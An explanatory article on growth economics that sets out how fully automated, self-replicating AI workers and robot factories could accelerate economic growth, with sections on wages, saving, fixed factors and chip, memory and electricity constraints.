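# Self-replicating AI workers, economic growth and the speed of AI takeoff

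## What the claim is and the economics it rests on

Economic growth is the rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries, it has averaged about 2 percent a year per person for roughly 150 years, fast enough to double average income within a working life. Some economists and AI researchers argue that growth could become ten or more times faster if machines could do all the work people now do, because industry could then manufacture more workers.

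Self-replication means that machines produce all the inputs for more machines like themselves, with no human labour. An AI worker is a running copy of an AI system that does a job a person would do, with a robot body where the job is physical. For example, a factory might make robots, some of which stay to make more robots. Others build and equip a second factory and work in the mines, smelters and power stations that supply both sites, while AI systems running on chips handle the design, purchasing and accounts. The second factory opens with its own robots, and the two factories build two more. The design need not improve from one factory to the next. If a factory and everything that supplies it take a year to reproduce, one factory becomes about a thousand in ten years.

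The unit that reproduces is an entire industrial economy, since a robot plant would soon stop without chip plants and copper mines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts based on US government tables of what each industry needs from the others, estimates that such an economy would double in about a year, assuming full automation and no other change in technology. It also argues that economists who expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at most are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. That is slightly overstated, because policy or weak demand could also hold growth down, but most of the argument does depend on full automation.

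### Why adding machines is not enough today

Output is everything an economy produces in a year, and gross domestic product (GDP) is its market value. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and computers they use to produce things. Part of that stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which economists call depreciation. Saving is the part of output that people do not consume, and it pays for new capital.

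A richer economy can save more and so build more capital, which raises output again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calls an input "accumulable" if it grows when output grows. Labour in a modern economy is not accumulable. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the plain-language version of a research paper, it is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows.

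An economy that adds only capital runs into diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of a world that makes more and more laptops. The first ones help people work better, but eventually there is nobody left to use another. In a textbook formula, output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3), where the exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while the amount of capital that wears out each year doubles.

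Eventually all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital. If technology and labour are both 1 and capital is 8, output is 2. If people save 24 percent of output, they invest 0.48 a year, and if 6 percent of the capital wears out each year, depreciation is also 0.48, so growth stops. If people then double their saving rate to 48 percent, capital rises to about 22.6 and output rises 41 percent, to about 2.8, before growth stops again.

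Solow (1987), in *Growth Theory and After*, his Nobel lecture, recalled how he came to this result in the 1950s. Earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate simply by doubling its saving rate, and Solow found that implausible. In his own model a higher saving rate brings a higher level of output and faster growth for a while, but the permanent growth of output per unit of labour depends entirely on technological progress in the broadest sense. His measurements attributed roughly 80 percent of US growth to technology, education and skills, according to NBER's *Robert M. Solow Won 1987 Nobel Prize for Analyzing Economic Growth*. (Machine labour would bring back something close to the older recipe, because an economy that builds its own workers always has labour to spare.)

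Technology has driven growth at a very steady pace. *The Facts of Economic Growth* records that GDP per person in the United States rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, explains that the most profitable inventions tend to be those that make each worker more productive, because labour is the scarcer input. In developed countries, workers' productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year.

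### Growth rates and doubling times

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 1,024 |

The table measures growth from one year's output to the next. Many growth models instead use a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant and gives a doubling time of 0.69 divided by the rate. The two conventions hardly differ at 2 percent, but the gap matters at high rates. A continuous rate of 100 percent a year multiplies output by 2.7 in a year and doubles it in a little over eight months.

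Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year for world output, about ten times the present rate. China never sustained more than about 10 percent, even during its fastest decades of catching up. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the paper behind Epoch AI's summary, uses the same threshold but measures growth from the highest output in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

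Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant and each doubling takes the same time. Growth accelerates when the growth rate rises. If the rate is proportional to output, each doubling of output halves the time to the next one. When the first doubling takes 16 years, the next ones take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. The whole series adds up to 32 years, at which point output is in theory infinite. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve of this general kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and it reaches infinity by 2047. Nobody takes this literally, and Davidson answers that a growth model holds only over some range and that physical limits would end the acceleration long before then. Factories that copy a fixed design produce exponential growth, however fast, and growth usually accelerates only if technology improves.

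GDP also differs from physical quantities such as the number of factories or robots, because it adds up unlike things at their prices and includes better medicines and safer cars as well as more steel. If robots became a thousand times more plentiful, their price would fall, so their measured value would rise by much less than a thousandfold. For this reason, *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns against taking literally its dollar figures for the make-up of a fast-growing economy.

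A further difficulty is that AI workers do not count as consumers in the national accounts. A country that doubles its population may double its GDP without making anyone richer, because the added people also consume. The output of AI workers has to appear either as new capital or as more goods per person. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could make explosive growth harder to reach if AI did little for research. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply GDP many times without new technology.

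### The loop between people and ideas

The growth of the last two centuries is unusual. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) reports that income in Sweden and Britain rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries with almost no lasting gain, despite important inventions. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* gives estimates of world income per person that rise from $130 in 5000 BC to $175 in 1500, an increase of about a third in 6,500 years. The population grew from 5 million to 425 million over the same period, so nearly all the extra output went into feeding more people.

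More people also meant more ideas. Jones (2024) writes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a thousand workers need a thousand computers, but one new idea can make any number of people more productive. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can build a second copy of every workplace and double its output using the ideas it already has. If its stock of ideas also grows, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

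Together, these form a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson uses this loop to explain why growth accelerated for most of history. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

The loop broke in the developed countries from about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer, and extra output went into higher incomes and better schooling. Growth in those countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards. The date fits the world as a whole less well, because DeLong's figures show world population growth still rising until the third quarter of the twentieth century. Since the loop broke, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has grown only steadily, which suggests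 that new ideas are becoming harder to find. The same theory therefore implies that as population growth slows, the growth of research and incomes should slow too, and Davidson also considered stagnation this century highly plausible.

Machine workers would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less money. Companies could then spend output on more labour, as farming societies once did by raising more children, and the larger workforce would again produce more ideas. He answers the objection that a century of automation has not raised the growth rate by arguing that people remain the limiting input until all of the work is automated.

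The historical evidence for the loop is uncertain. Davidson supports the loop with Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were long isolated from one another, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. But five cases are few, and the ancient data are poor. Roodman found that the Industrial Revolution came on faster than his own model allowed for, which fits a rival view that growth made a single jump around that time. The acceleration may also have ended more because research became harder in the twentieth century than because birth rates fell. Davidson tested that idea in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. This result depends on the models, which he gave about a 75 percent chance of being the right account of modern growth.

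He concluded in 2021 that the robot scenario had a better than one-in-three chance of producing explosive growth, after allowing for bottlenecks and other objections. He also saw no sign of such growth in the economic data of the time, and took that as a reason to doubt it would come within two decades. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise calls an acceleration distinctly possible, though he expects tasks that resist automation to delay it.

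### Three separate drivers

Two years after Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu split the case into three parts that can fail separately. The first is the loop just described. They used published estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find, and calculated that growth would accelerate even if doubling all the machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raised output by only about 60 percent.

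The second driver needs no new ideas. If AI workers are cheap enough, investment alone can multiply them quickly. Using 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of the computation a human brain performs, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model passes 30 percent once the economy saves a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate by Western standards. The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the economy would have to save everything it produces. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes little depreciation. If 30 percent of the machines wear out each year, the required saving rate rises from 20 to about 40 percent.

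Their third driver is a level effect, a one-time rise in output rather than a permanent change in its growth rate. If AI did 90 percent of tasks in practically unlimited quantity, and all existing workers and equipment moved to the remaining 10 percent, output would end up about 32 times higher, even under a pessimistic assumption about how much the remaining tasks limit total output. That is growth of 41 percent a year if spread over ten years, or 9 percent a year over forty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of the three arguments, partly because the supply of AI labour was far from unlimited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the US labour force.

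They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their estimate is bolder than it looks next to Davidson's, because only Davidson's assumes that the robots exist. The objections they took most seriously included regulation and the possibility that automation could take a century or more.

### Self-replication and self-improvement

The first two drivers correspond to self-replication and self-improvement, which people often conflate. Self-replication multiplies machines of a given design. Self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes later AI, chips or robots better or cheaper. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from AI systems that can design and build still more capable ones. In the factory, if each robot builds one robot a year, the robot population doubles every year for as long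 as materials last. If research then enables each robot to build two a year, growth accelerates and the population triples every year.

Either process could happen without the other. A country could fill up with automated factories whose design never changes, or an AI company could have its systems discover better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips while people still drive the trucks and lay the bricks. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone raises growth dramatically in almost all the standard models, while automating research alone may or may not do so, depending on how well many AI researchers can work in parallel and on whether other limits on research remain. Rapid progress by AI systems in AI research is therefore weak evidence about how fast factories could reproduce, and a slow start in robotics does not rule out rapid progress in software.

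Both processes are relevant to what AI researchers call takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that transforms the world. A takeoff is fast or gradual depending on how long that transition takes, though writers disagree about which events should mark its beginning and end.

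## How growth changes when machines can make more workers

In the textbook formula, adding capital runs into diminishing returns because the number of workers stays the same. Trammell and Korinek begin instead with an economy in which machines can replace people in every kind of work:

output = A × K + B × L

K is the stock of machines and L is the number of human workers. In a year, one machine produces A and one worker produces B. Because the economy can turn its output into more machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Doubling the stock of machines doubles what they produce, however few people work with them.

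If people save a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, growth approaches sA − d as the contribution of human workers becomes negligible. Suppose that a machine can build half a machine a year (A = 0.5) and that 5 percent of machines wear out. If people save 25 percent of output, growth is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5 percent a year, and output doubles in about 9 years. If they save 80 percent, growth is 35 percent and output doubles in 2 years. A higher saving rate speeds up growth permanently in this model, even without new technology, whereas in Solow's model it does so only for a while.

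Replication alone does not guarantee explosive growth, as the 7.5 percent case shows. If people saved only 10 percent, this economy would not grow at all. For output to grow 30 percent a year, they would have to save about 62 percent. To reach the same growth with a saving rate of 25 percent, each machine would have to build about 1.25 machines a year. Growth therefore depends heavily on A, and hence on how quickly real factories, chip plants and mines could build copies of themselves.

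The equation also assumes that machines can make machines without human help. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out what this requires. In their main example, a robot factory needs both equipment and work. Even with unlimited equipment, a person can produce at most two robots during a robot's working life. A robot that does more than half as much work as a person can therefore produce more than one robot, and the robot population can grow by itself. If a robot does half as much or less, robots cannot replace themselves, so people remain necessary and growth eventually stops. In a simplified version by Trammell and Korinek, robots replace people completely in the rest of the economy but do too little work in the robot factory to replace themselves. Growth still stops, but at a higher level of output.

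### Better machines and the supply of savings

Growth accelerates if A rises. If the saving rate is 25 percent and A starts at 0.5 and improves by 3 percent a year, growth would rise from 7.5 percent to 20 percent after about 23 years and to 45 percent after another 23. Trammell and Korinek also expect inventors to concentrate on better machines once machines can do all the work, whereas inventors now mostly try to make workers more productive.

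Growth also depends on how much people save, and people who are getting rich quickly might stop saving. Their saving depends on their patience and on how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a sacrifice now for more later. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses standard values for both. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost.) With A at 0.5 and 10 percent of machines wearing out each year, people in the model save 56 percent of output, and growth settles at 18 percent. If A doubled, the paper's formulas imply that saving would fall to 53 percent but growth would rise to 43 percent, because the higher return on each machine far outweighs the fall in saving. Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving can stop the acceleration only if people's willingness to postpone consumption keeps falling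 as they grow richer, and falls fast enough.

A saving rate of 56 percent is still far above what rich countries save now, and it assumes a single typical household that owns everything. Who receives the income also matters. In a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, young people save half their wages, and old people live off their investments and then spend the capital itself. Better robots raise the incomes of the old for one period but lower the wages of the young, who then invest less, so output falls below its original level. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes instead that only capital owners and skilled workers save, and finds that automation is good for growth and bad for equality. This assumption is closer to present behaviour, since people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly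 on capital.

### When machine workers become worth building

Full automation could begin without a new invention. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models an economy in which machines able to do human work are possible from the start, but nobody builds them because people are cheaper. As the economy grows, wages rise and computers get cheaper, until a machine worker earns enough to repay its cost.

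Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages alone would eventually make machine workers worth buying, even if the machines never improved or became cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs $1 million and investors need a return of 10 percent a year on any machine. The machine worker then has to do $100,000 worth of work a year, so nobody buys one while a person does the same job for $50,000. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, they reach $100,000 after 35 years. From then on, investors divide their money between ordinary equipment and machine workers, and the economy can make all its own labour.

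They conclude that rapid growth with a falling labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) will probably arrive at some point, whether or not today's data suggest it is near. Their conclusion depends on wages continuing to rise. At the same rate of wage growth, a machine worker costing $10 million would not become profitable for about 150 years, and it might never do so if slower population growth halted research and wage growth. The argument therefore gives more support for expecting automation eventually than for predicting when it will happen.

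Hanson also estimated how much growth would change. He assigned 25 percent of output to labour, 2 percent to computers and 50 percent to other capital, which left 23 percent for inputs that do not grow. He assumed that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the threshold, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months.

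Most of this jump comes from the assumption about computer prices. Turning labour into something the economy can build roughly doubles the growth rate. The remaining factor of five comes from the rapid fall in computer prices, which affected only 2 percent of the economy before the threshold and affects 27 percent after it. If prices stopped falling at the threshold, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 4.3 percent afterwards, no faster than before.

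He called his estimates conservative, partly because in his main model faster growth does not speed up research. But the model also assumes that machines never wear out and are ready for use as soon as someone pays for them, and both assumptions raise the estimates. He also cited his own extrapolation of past growth, whose central estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, but this has not happened.

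### Inputs that machines cannot multiply

The 23 percent in Hanson's calculation stands for things such as land, which economists call fixed factors. Suppose that land receives 5 percent of income and machines receive the rest, and that technology improves by 1 percent a year. In the long run the stock of machines grows as fast as output, at a rate g, and contributes 0.95 × g to growth. Technology contributes the other 1 percent. So g = 1 percent + 0.95 × g, which gives g = 20 percent. In general,

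long-run growth = technology growth ÷ the fixed factor's share of income

Labour is the main fixed factor in today's economy and receives about two thirds of income, so when population is constant, the same 1 percent improvement in technology produces growth of only 1.5 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek use this comparison to argue that full automation would raise growth more than tenfold, even if technology improved no faster than it does now.

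| Share of income going to fixed factors | Long-run growth if technology improves 1 percent a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent (about labour's share today) | 1.5 percent | 46 years |
| 23 percent | 4.3 percent | 16 years |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 7 years |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 3.5 years |
| 1 percent | 100 percent | 8 months |

The saving rate does not appear in this formula because, as in Solow's model, higher saving cannot permanently raise growth when there is a fixed factor. But a small fixed factor takes a long time to slow growth. If land had a 5 percent share in the economy that saves 80 percent and grows by 35 percent a year, then even with no improvement in technology, growth would still be 23 percent after the stock of machines had risen a thousandfold, and 15 percent after it had risen a millionfold. Physical limits could well matter before this process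 ends.

The result is very sensitive to the fixed factor's share of income, and nobody knows what that share would be after full automation. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share has not risen appreciably. But scarce labour also limits demand for land and minerals today, so the estimate is weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many machines. The formula also assumes that the share stays constant. If machines are a poor replacement for the fixed factor, its share rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and growth stops.

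### What happens to human workers

In the equation with A and B, human workers keep producing the same amount while machines produce more and more. If each produces half of output at first, the labour share falls after ten years to 20 percent in the economy growing at 7.5 percent, and to about 1.4 percent in the one growing at 35 percent.

Wages could rise or fall as labor's share of output shrinks toward zero, because a smaller share of a rapidly growing total may still be a larger amount. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and no resource is scarce, the wage equals B and rises only when people become more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages stay the same once enough capital has accumulated for everyone. If their skills differ, some residents lose, but residents' total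 wages rise.

Wages do better if machines are good but imperfect replacements for workers. The elasticity of substitution is higher the more easily one input replaces another. If it is above one, output can keep growing through the addition of machines alone. At an elasticity of two, wages grow half as fast as output, so output growth of 20 percent a year would raise wages by 10 percent a year, even as the labour share fell towards zero. Ray and Mookherjee reach a similar result in an economy with many occupations. All wages can rise without limit if people always keep a large enough advantage over robots in some jobs and the cost of retraining for those jobs stays bounded.

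Wages can also fall. Workers today are productive partly because they have trucks, drills and computers. If capital earns more in fully automated factories, investors will put less of it into equipment for people. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition, when equipment receives a third of income in the businesses that employ people, wages decline unless those workers' productivity improves more than half as fast as the robots'.

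Scarce land puts downward pressure on wages, because machine workers compete with people for it. If all technological progress goes into machines and machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall. But if land's share of income is 5 percent, wages still rise whenever the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20, so scarce land alone makes wages fall only when machines are almost perfect substitutes.

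Hanson's model combines perfect substitutes with a large fixed share and rapidly falling computer prices. After the threshold, wages halve every two years along with the price of computers, and could drop below what a person needs to live. People who own a constant share of the capital would still grow rich. Wages would instead rise with the economy if customers insisted that humans provide certain services. If such services kept labour's share at 5 percent, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

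Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, is more optimistic about total wages. In his model, AI can do any job given enough computing power. When AI does the same work as a person, that person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages then stop growing, while output continues to grow as fast as computing power. But he proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI. Otherwise, some workers could raise total output by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently.

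He notes that the proof fails if the AI economy uses up a finite resource that people also need. The proof is also limited because the earlier economy in his comparison has no machines. People in the separate zone would therefore lose nothing if capital went elsewhere, whereas today's workers might. In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) reach a related conclusion. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if it makes investment goods cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest it has.

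### A rise and then a fall in wages

Wages may also rise for years before they fall. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation they require, and let machines take over the simpler ones first. Early automation raises wages because machines are plentiful, so giving them more tasks increases output, while people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are still necessary. As those tasks run out, too many people are left to do them, and wages fall.

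The turning point depends on the number of machines as well as on what they can do. If one unit of machines does as much as one person on an automated task, people stop being scarcer than machines when the automated share of tasks exceeds the machines' share of the combined stock of machines and people. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of machines per person and 61 percent of tasks automated. If nobody built any more machines, people would stop being scarcer when automation reached 82 percent. Investment postpones that point by adding machines, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

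They simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5 years, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. Under the chosen parameter values, wages end about 64 percent below their starting level in both cases, and output then grows by 18 percent a year.

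The 18 percent growth rate follows from the assumption that A is 0.5. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. The final wage is also uncertain, because data from an economy in which people and machines depend on each other cannot show how much people would produce when competing with machines at the same tasks. Trammell and Korinek point out that a different calibration could match the same data and imply a different wage after full automation. They consider the initial rise more reliable.

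In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates many tasks but always leaves some for people. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made machines plentiful again. Wages do worse if production also depends on a factor in fixed supply that receives 10 percent of income, because it limits how many machines are worth building. In that case, even if automation continues at its historical pace and never takes over every task, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

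A government could keep wages rising by reserving some work for people. In the 20-year case, the policy that maximises wage growth starts to restrict automation in the fourteenth year. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses nearly all the output it could have had.

### If only machine-making is automated

Machines could also multiply quickly even if people were still needed to produce consumer goods and services. For example, mines, chip plants and robot factories could be automated while hospitals, schools and restaurants still need human staff. Trammell and Korinek model this by assuming that machines alone produce machines, but consumer goods and services require both machines and people. In this case s is the share of machines that make other machines.

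If 80 percent of them do so, and the other numbers are as before, the stock of machines grows by 35 percent a year. If a third of the income from producing consumer goods goes to machines and two thirds to people, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines, or nearly 12 percent a year. Consumption then doubles about every six years, while the stock of machines doubles about every two. Wages rise at the same rate as consumption, and the labour share in the consumer goods industries stays at two thirds.

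This combination of rapid growth and a constant labour share requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer industries, and Trammell and Korinek set it aside as a special case. If the elasticity is higher, machines take over those industries too and the labour share falls, while if it is lower, the shortage of people limits consumption. At an elasticity of one half and the same starting shares, even an unlimited number of machines could raise consumption by only 50 percent unless people also became more productive.

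## Copying AI workers: chips, electricity and data

A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one takes just as long. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so the developer pays for the training once and can then load the file onto any number of suitable chips. Each copy starts with everything the original learned. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the average ability of human researchers has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research. A company running copies of its best model would avoid this problem because each copy would be as capable as the original.

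The hardware is not free to copy. Every running copy occupies chips and memory and draws electricity, so

number of AI workers = computing capacity ÷ computing needed per worker

Computing capacity grows as companies install chips, and each AI worker needs less of it as programmers find more efficient ways to run a model. Efficiency has improved more than threefold a year over the past five years, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If capacity also tripled each year, the potential workforce would grow ninefold a year. Companies have so far used much of the efficiency gain to run larger models that reason for longer, which improves each worker instead of adding more workers.

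### How many workers the chips could run

Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Trammell and Korinek base their estimate of the computing each AI worker needs on the human brain. They use a figure of about 10^15 operations a second from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years.

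The brain figure is very uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range is about 10^13 to 10^17, so the same chips might run a billion researchers or only 100,000. This uncertainty matters less because the number of chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, a hundredfold error changes the date at which a given workforce becomes possible by about five and a half years.

Another method counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that AI models produce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output matches the token count of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to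 between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain method gives about 100,000 for the same hardware.

The token count covers only tasks that AI can already do, and today's models are not yet general replacements for employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

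### What an AI worker costs

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. It can perform roughly 30 × 10^15 operations a second at low numerical precision, enough for 30 brains on the central estimate. The server can run all 8,760 hours of the year and a full-time employee works about 2,000, so those 30 brains could do the work of about 130 employees. That comes to roughly $3,300 of capital per worker. (The 10 million virtual researchers work out at only about one per H100, because each works around the clock and the chips run at higher precision.)

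Rented out 80 percent of the time at $2.50 per chip per hour, the server earns about $140,000 a year, or $1,100 per AI worker. The table shows how these figures change if an AI worker needs more computing than the central estimate. The last column shows how long a server takes to repay its cost, before running costs, if each AI worker replaces a person paid $70,000 a year.

| Computing needed, relative to the central estimate | Workers per server | Capital per worker | Rent per worker per year | Time to repay the capital |
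|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | $3,300 | $1,100 | 17 days |
| 10 | 13 | $33,000 | $11,000 | 6 months |
| 65 | 2 | $210,000 | $70,000 | 3 years |
| 100 | 1.3 | $330,000 | $110,000 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | $3.3 million | $1.1 million | 47 years |

AI labour is still cheap at ten times the central estimate. At about 65 times, which is within Carlsmith's range, it costs as much as the employee. At 1,000 times, a server would be obsolete long before it repaid its cost, and the electricity alone would cost about $80,000 a year per worker at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even this thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in a little over six years if the number of copies per chip kept tripling every year.

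The $3,300 figure is probably too low, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving AI models achieve 5 to 30 percent of that speed, which would raise the capital per worker to between $11,000 and $65,000. The prices customers paid in 2025 also suggest that AI labour is cheap for the tasks it can do. An hour of an engineer's debugging cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10.

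The market price of an AI worker may also differ greatly from the cost of supplying it. As long as chips are scarce, employers who could use one to replace a $70,000 employee will bid up the price of renting them. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a knowledge worker's job. Its owner would have the money and the motive to buy more chips, which would earn more money. This would be a form of self-replication carried out through the chip industry, although that industry still needs a great many people.

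### Chip output and the memory shortage

Analysts add up different AI chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million of these by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold. The second figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which can matter more than arithmetic speed when a model works through a long task. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

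Most of this growth comes from AI taking a larger share of a slowly growing economy. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Seven more doublings would take it above current world output. Epoch AI concludes that the leading companies could not keep quadrupling their computing power every year for long unless AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

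AI sales are rising quickly enough to pay for some of the expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the expansion still uses up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Rising revenue also shows only that customers value AI, which doesn't mean total output is growing faster.

AI chip production depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor and is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI judged that this memory was perhaps the tightest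 constraint on production in late 2025.

The shortage has since spread to ordinary memory. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported in August that the cost of the two main kinds, DRAM and NAND, had risen by more than 300 percent in a year. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes IDC's forecast from December. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. New capacity will probably go to AI and servers first, and IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028. It expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025.

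### Would chips limit the first doublings?

In the earlier estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, chips are a modest part of the total cost. At $3,300 each, software replacements for the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would cost about $12 trillion, a tenth of annual world output. If computing and robot bodies both cost ten times as much as assumed and factories kept their current hours, the estimated doubling time would rise to just over two years. Supporters of the estimate therefore expect higher spending to overcome any shortage of chips.

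Sceptics doubt that spending can speed up chipmaking, because the industry is complex and its plants and machines take years to build. They also point out that a national average can hide a bottleneck within a larger industry. A shortage of lithography machines would stop the production of advanced chips even if the machines made up only a small share of total cost.

Fast growth can continue despite long construction times, but it is harder to start. If a chip plant takes two years to build and demand doubles every year, the industry must always have three times its present capacity under construction. At 5 percent annual growth, it needs only about a tenth of its present capacity under construction. To supply a sudden boom, companies would have to order the additional plants two years before it began.

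In the meantime, AI companies can take manufacturing capacity from other products. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (which joins the processor and memory into one unit), but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, the processors themselves. Diverting logic dies from phones and computers could therefore have doubled the supply of AI processors three times, though less capacity is left to divert now. About half of all memory capacity is already committed to AI, so diverting all the rest could only double the supply of memory for AI once more.

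Manufacturers could also make more chips with older methods that do not need ASML's most advanced machines, but those chips would use more electricity per operation. Chip production seems more likely to delay the first few doublings than to set the long-run rate of growth. That judgement depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. If each one needed 100 times the central estimate, replacing the world's workforce would require chips and data centres worth about ten years of world output, and chip production would largely determine the whole economy's growth rate.

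### Electricity for data centres

An eight-chip server with its cooling draws about 12 kilowatts. On the central estimate it runs 130 workers, so each uses 92 watts, close to what a human body uses at rest. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for each worker costs about $80 a year. A billion such workers would need 92 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. If each needed ten times as much computing, they would need nearly twice the US total.

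Supplying the power is therefore harder than paying for it. By late 2025 AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York State. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecasts more than 10 in 2027.

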